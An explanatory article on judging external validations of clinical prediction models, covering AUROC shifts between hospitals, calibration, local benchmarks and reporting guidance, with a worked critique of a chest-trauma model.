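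Many hospitals may not update the models they use. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) found 56 models in clinical use and reported that only 13% had been updated since their introduction. A local model that starts 0.05 ahead could lose that advantage if nobody maintains it, whereas a vendor may keep an imported model up to date for many hospitals at once.

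A model with regulatory approval still needs a local test. Pacmed Critical has a CE mark, which certifies that it meets European safety requirements. But according to de Hond and colleagues, neither this certification nor approval by the US Food and Drug Administration required evidence about external validity or the need to retrain. Retraining also changes the version that the regulator assessed, so the model may need a new assessment each time, depending on the country and on who makes the change.

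Most of these costs are about the same for small and large hospitals, while the gain grows with the number of patients. A gain of 0.005 in net benefit is equivalent to five or six more true positives a year in Leiden, but about fifty in a hospital group with 10,000 discharges. Vickers and colleagues note that any increase in net benefit is worth having in theory, but that the calculation leaves out the time and effort needed to obtain it. For a single hospital with a gap of 0.02, recalibrating the imported model will often be a better use of that time.

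## Judging a published external validation

A reader who has only the published paper can't retrain any models, but can often work out how strong a conclusion the reported score supports. It helps to first know how scores usually change between hospitals.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) identified 572 studies that used machine learning to predict acute deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested their model at a hospital that contributed no development data. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at these hospitals (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

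In the remaining 45%, the AUROC changed by 0.05 or less in either direction, which many readers would call stable. The eICU sepsis model belongs in this group because its AUROC rose by 0.02, but a local model did much better. The review compared only home and transfer scores, so it can't show how many of the other models with stable scores would also do much worse than a local model.

Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that a notable rise suggests a difference in case mix, which makes the home and transfer scores incomparable. If researchers can't define the two cohorts well enough to prevent this, they advise also reporting the score of a model trained only on the validation data, which they call a "potentially overfit" upper limit. But a properly tested local model can fall well short of the true limit when it has few patients to train on. The advice is also useful more widely than they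 suggest, because a steady or falling score can hide a gap too.

The average fall of 0.037 may be too large or too small. When a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation, which inflates the internal score and exaggerates the fall. But models that someone chose to validate may transfer better than the rest, in which case the average understates the typical fall. The evidence also comes from few places, since 67 of the 84 validated studies used a version of MIMIC, whose patients all come from one Boston hospital.

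### What one stable result is worth

van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how much the AUROC of a single model varies from one setting to another. They analyzed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models. After they allowed for chance, the AUROCs of a typical model had a standard deviation of about 0.055 between settings. A model that averages 0.70 would therefore score anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where someone tests it.

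With that much variation, agreement between two hospitals is often a coincidence. The model's scores at two randomly chosen hospitals will be within 0.02 of each other about a fifth of the time, even if both have unlimited patients. So a paper that reports 0.75 at the hospital where the model was developed and 0.76 at another is weak evidence that the model will score 0.75 at a third.

Additional validations improve the prediction only modestly. Under a simple normal model with the same standard deviation, one large external validation predicts the next hospital's AUROC to within about 0.15. Five validations narrow this to 0.12, and more cannot narrow it below 0.11, because the model's true AUROC varies between hospitals. The median model in the registry had only two validations. van Leeuwen and colleagues found that with fewer than five, the usual statistical methods grossly underestimate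 the uncertainty. They propose estimating the variation from the other models in the registry.

The spread of 0.055 combines differences in patients, care and record keeping with errors in the models, so it doesn't show how often a local model would do better. It also comes from models for cardiovascular disease, and other fields may differ. Individual models can vary much more. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of kidney injury models, lists a 2026 model with an AUROC of 0.720 in internal validation and 0.577 and 0.798 in two external validations. If its developers had only had the second external dataset, they could have reported that the model performed better externally than internally.

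### A score that rose from 0.80 to 0.96

Battle, Hutchings and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting outcomes after blunt chest wall trauma*, used the records of 274 patients at one Welsh trauma center to build a model that predicts complications after a blow to the chest. Its five predictors are age, the number of broken ribs, chronic lung disease, use of blood thinners before the injury, and blood oxygen. The model's AUROC was 0.80 at the Welsh center and 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.98) in 237 patients at seven hospitals in England and Wales.

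Battle and colleagues called this discrimination excellent and concluded that emergency departments could use the model safely. They also called the rise very unusual and advised caution in interpreting it. A reader can test the conclusion by checking, in order, the cohort and outcome definitions, the spread of predicted risks, calibration, and any local benchmark and how well the researchers trained it.

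#### Cohort and outcome

The new patients were clearly different from those at the trauma center. Their median age was 57 rather than 69, and they typically had one broken rib rather than three. Among them, 21% had chronic lung disease rather than 56%, and 43% had complications rather than 59%.

The outcome also depended on local practice, because it included admission to intensive care, and the trauma center routinely sent patients there if they needed an epidural for pain. Some patients may have counted as having complications because of this rule. The home data came from old medical notes, and the researchers assumed no lung disease if the notes didn't mention it. At the new hospitals, staff collected the data as patients arrived. Both differences could have blurred the link between predictors and complications at home, which would make the home score too low.

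The published numbers also contain errors. The table of patient characteristics lists 161 patients without complications and 103 with them at the new hospitals, a total of 264 instead of 237. The printed percentages imply 134 without complications, and 161 is the number of trauma center patients who had complications. In another table, which supposedly describes only the trauma center, the figures for age, ribs and oxygen match those of the new patients. These may be copying mistakes, but if the same mix-up affected the data behind the model, the 0.96 would not be an external result.

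#### Spread of predicted risk

Riley and colleagues recommend showing how the linear predictor is distributed, ideally with separate figures for patients with and without the outcome. From the mean and standard deviation (SD) in each group, a reader can roughly reconstruct the AUROC:

AUROC ≈ Φ(difference between the means / √(SD₁² + SD₂²))

In the heart attack example, the linear predictor averages −1.74 among patients who died and −3.65 among survivors, with standard deviations of 1.79 and 1.36. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.80, and the actual value is 0.81.

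Battle and colleagues don't report these figures, but a reader can approximate them from the model's weights and the table of patient characteristics by treating medians as means, converting interquartile ranges into standard deviations, and assuming that the predictors are unrelated within each group.

| | Trauma center | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group means | 1.27 | 2.28 |
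| √(SD₁² + SD₂²) | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Approximate AUROC | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Reported AUROC | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The reported 0.96 therefore fits the paper's description of the patients. More than half of the difference at the new hospitals comes from broken ribs. The median number of broken ribs there was three among patients with complications and zero among the others. At the trauma center, the medians were three and two, respectively.

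More varied patients can't explain the whole rise. By the same rough method, the model-based c-statistic is only about 0.8. This is the c-statistic the model would have if its predicted risks were exactly right for the new patients. For the c-statistic to reach 0.96, the log-odds of complications would have to rise about three times as fast as the model predicts. Either the predictors had stronger effects at the new hospitals or better records made their effects easier to see.

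#### Calibration

If the effects were three times as strong, the model's predicted risks would be much too close to 50%. A predicted risk of 30% might mean a true risk of about 7%, and a predicted 70% might mean about 93%. The calibration slope would show this, but the paper doesn't report one. In their own study, Battle and colleagues relied on a plot and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed outcomes in groups of patients. Riley and colleagues advise against that test because the grouping is arbitrary and the result doesn't measure the size or direction of any error.

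Battle and colleagues found that calibration was worse at the new hospitals, so they raised the intercept from 3.72 to 3.97. They explain the correction by the lower rate of complications there. But a higher intercept raises every patient's predicted odds, in this case by 28%, so the original model must have predicted too few complications. They also report that the correction improved discrimination, which a new intercept can't do.

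One measure of calibration is rarely enough. In Riley and colleagues' heart attack example, the observed number of deaths was very close to the predicted number (1.01 times as many), but the calibration slope was 0.72, which means the predictions were too extreme.

Many papers report no calibration results, so readers cannot check a model's calibration. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) identified calibration results in only 36.2% of 1,063 studies. In the review of kidney injury models, 11 of the 13 studies in the main table reported no calibration results.

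#### Local benchmark

The paper doesn't compare the model with a locally trained one, but this matters little here. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the oracle gap at these hospitals is at most 0.04. If the data are sound, the model ranked these patients about as well as any model could.

The score doesn't support using the predicted risks as they are, or expecting 0.96 elsewhere. To justify either, one would want a check of the original data, a calibration curve with its slope, and results for each of the seven hospitals. The hospitals averaged only 34 patients each, so several might have to be combined. The home and transfer scores average 0.88. If scores vary as much as van Leeuwen and colleagues found for cardiovascular models, another hospital's score could easily be as low as 0.75.

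### Benchmarks in papers about new models

A paper that introduces a new model sometimes also shows an older model's oracle gap. Researchers often test older models on the same patients as the new one, and if they trained the new model on that population, it can serve as a local benchmark.

In *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a heart-risk model on part of a study of 6,814 American adults from four racial and ethnic groups. They compared it with two widely used calculators on 1,974 other participants. The scores below are a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time. Each pair of rows uses the outcome that its calculator was designed to predict.

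| Model | Score | Predicted events / observed events |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.777 | 1.70 |
| New model, same outcome | 0.802 | 1.04 |
| Framingham | 0.789 | 1.44 |
| New model, same outcome | 0.813 | 0.97 |

The gaps are only about 0.025, but the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted 70% more events than occurred. Anyone who wants to use the equations in a similar population should recalibrate them before considering a replacement.

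Even these modest gaps may overstate the problem with the old weights. The new model had 22 predictors, including measurements from CT scans that the calculators don't use, so part of its lead comes from extra information. Its developers also had an incentive to tune it well, whereas they applied the calculators as published. In a second population of lung-screening participants, nobody had measured blood pressure, cholesterol or kidney function. Lai and colleagues gave the calculators standard values instead, so that comparison is a poor guide to how the calculators would perform with complete records.

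For any local benchmark, a reader should check how many patients in the training data had the outcome, how the researchers chose the model's settings, and whether the paper shows that the test patients were separate from the training patients. The reader should also check what the model learned. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 in a random split of its own data. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the type of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's original performance had come from information other than the fracture itself, so using 0.78 as a benchmark could make a sound imported model look bad.

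The confidence intervals in most papers treat the model as fixed, although a different sample of development patients would have produced a different model, as Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*. In their case study, variation due to the development sample accounted for 12% of the total variance in the Brier score and 78% in the calibration slope. An interval for the slope that included this variation would be about twice as wide as the usual one. A hospital deciding whether to install a particular product can use the usual interval, because it would get exactly that model. The wider interval matters for broader claims, such as that a set of predictors works in a new population.

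### Borrowing a benchmark from MIMIC or eICU

Many intensive care studies use the same public databases, so a reader can often find a published local model for comparison. In the study of four intensive care datasets, networks trained and tested on MIMIC-IV had AUROCs between 0.780 and 0.888 for kidney injury. If a new paper reported an AUROC of 0.70 for an imported model tested on MIMIC-IV with the same definitions, the best published local model's AUROC would be almost 0.19 higher, a gap too large to be explained by small differences in method.

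Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data. A model that used trends in each patient's measurements scored 0.870 on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital. With one feature removed, it scored 0.819 on 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals.

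In the four-dataset study, a local network for predicting death on MIMIC-IV scored 0.869, close to Pike's 0.870. The difference doesn't measure the oracle gap, because the tasks were different. Pike's model predicted, 48 hours after admission to intensive care, whether a patient would die anywhere in the hospital, and Pike left out everyone who stayed for less than 48 hours. The local network predicted, after 24 hours, whether a patient would die in intensive care, and its patients only had to stay for 30 hours. Either task could be easier, so the similar scores are not evidence that Pike's model is as good as a local one.

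The choice of features can also affect the score. When Pike used only the latest value of most measurements, the AUROC on eICU was 0.790 instead of 0.819. On MIMIC-IV, it ranged from 0.849 with the latest values to 0.876 with trends and the timing of measurements. A difference of 0.03 between two papers could therefore come entirely from data preparation. Before comparing scores, a reader should confirm that both papers used the same version of the database, the same rules for including patients, the same outcome and the same time of prediction.

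A benchmark from eICU is also limited because it averages over about 200 hospitals and isn't local to any of them. Adding the timing of measurements to Pike's transferred model improved its predictions at 48% of the eICU hospitals. Pike also trained models within eICU and found that timing helped them on average, which suggests the transferred model didn't capture something useful. But Pike compares those models by log loss, a measure of error in the predicted risks, and a difference in log loss can't be converted into an oracle gap in AUROC.

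### What guidance asks for

The *BMJ* series that includes Riley and colleagues' article sets out five steps for an external validation: obtain a suitable dataset, make the predictions, measure performance, assess clinical usefulness and report clearly. None of them involves training a local model, and Riley and colleagues state that external validation "does not involve refitting the model". This rule is sensible because a refitted model is no longer the one a hospital is considering. Researchers can follow it and still train a separate local model for comparison.

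Riley and colleagues recommend using questions from PROBAST, a tool for assessing the risk of bias in prediction studies, to judge whether a dataset is suitable. For example, did the researchers define the outcome the same way for all participants, and would every predictor be available when doctors use the model? These questions cover the first of the checks above, and the *BMJ* series covers spread and calibration in detail. A study could follow all of this guidance without providing any indication of how well a local model would do.

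TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI are newer versions of TRIPOD, which Riley and colleagues recommend for reporting, and PROBAST that cover machine learning. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review, used PROBAST+AI and judged 50 studies to have a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models. Its pooled AUROC from external validations was 0.794, with very large differences between studies. A low risk of bias would make such an AUROC more trustworthy, but would not show the best AUROC possible with the same patients.

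Rockenschaub and colleagues' review is thus unusual in recommending a local benchmark, and it recommends one only for cohorts that researchers can't make comparable. The lack of a local benchmark isn't a sign of careless work, since researchers who followed the *BMJ* series closely would have had no reason to include one.

### Local testing and multi-site testing

Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on external validation. They argue that good results elsewhere neither guarantee that a model will work at a given hospital nor show that it is useful there. In their view, each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly.

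Because AUROC varies between hospitals, even unlimited outside validations would predict a hospital's AUROC only to within about 0.11, whereas a local test with 100 cases among 1,000 patients measures it to within about 0.05.

Another reason to repeat the test is that a model's performance can change over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died, so the predicted death rate had gone from about 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing overestimate.

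Local testing is slow for small hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that require at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year and an outcome that affects 4% of them needs two and a half years to reach 100, and the model may have drifted by then.

Testing at many sites can expose an unreliable model before any hospital spends that time. One model of death from COVID-19 had a pooled AUROC of 0.77 across 24 cohorts in 16 countries. But the 95% range for a new setting ran from 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and from 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths. The model could predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital and only about half as many in another. A test at a single hospital would not have shown this variation.

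Van Calster and colleagues recommend multi-site studies to measure how much performance varies, and a local validation before use. Rockenschaub and colleagues add that the sites should match the intended use, so a model meant for Germany should be tested across relevant German hospitals. A hospital is better off using multi-site results to choose which models to consider, and then a local validation to decide whether to use one.

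Neither kind of study can measure an oracle gap without locally trained models. A multi-site study is well suited to measuring it, because each site with enough patients could train its own model and test it alongside the imported one. A small gap at nearly all of those sites would be much stronger evidence that the imported model's weights transfer than a stable AUROC at any one of them.
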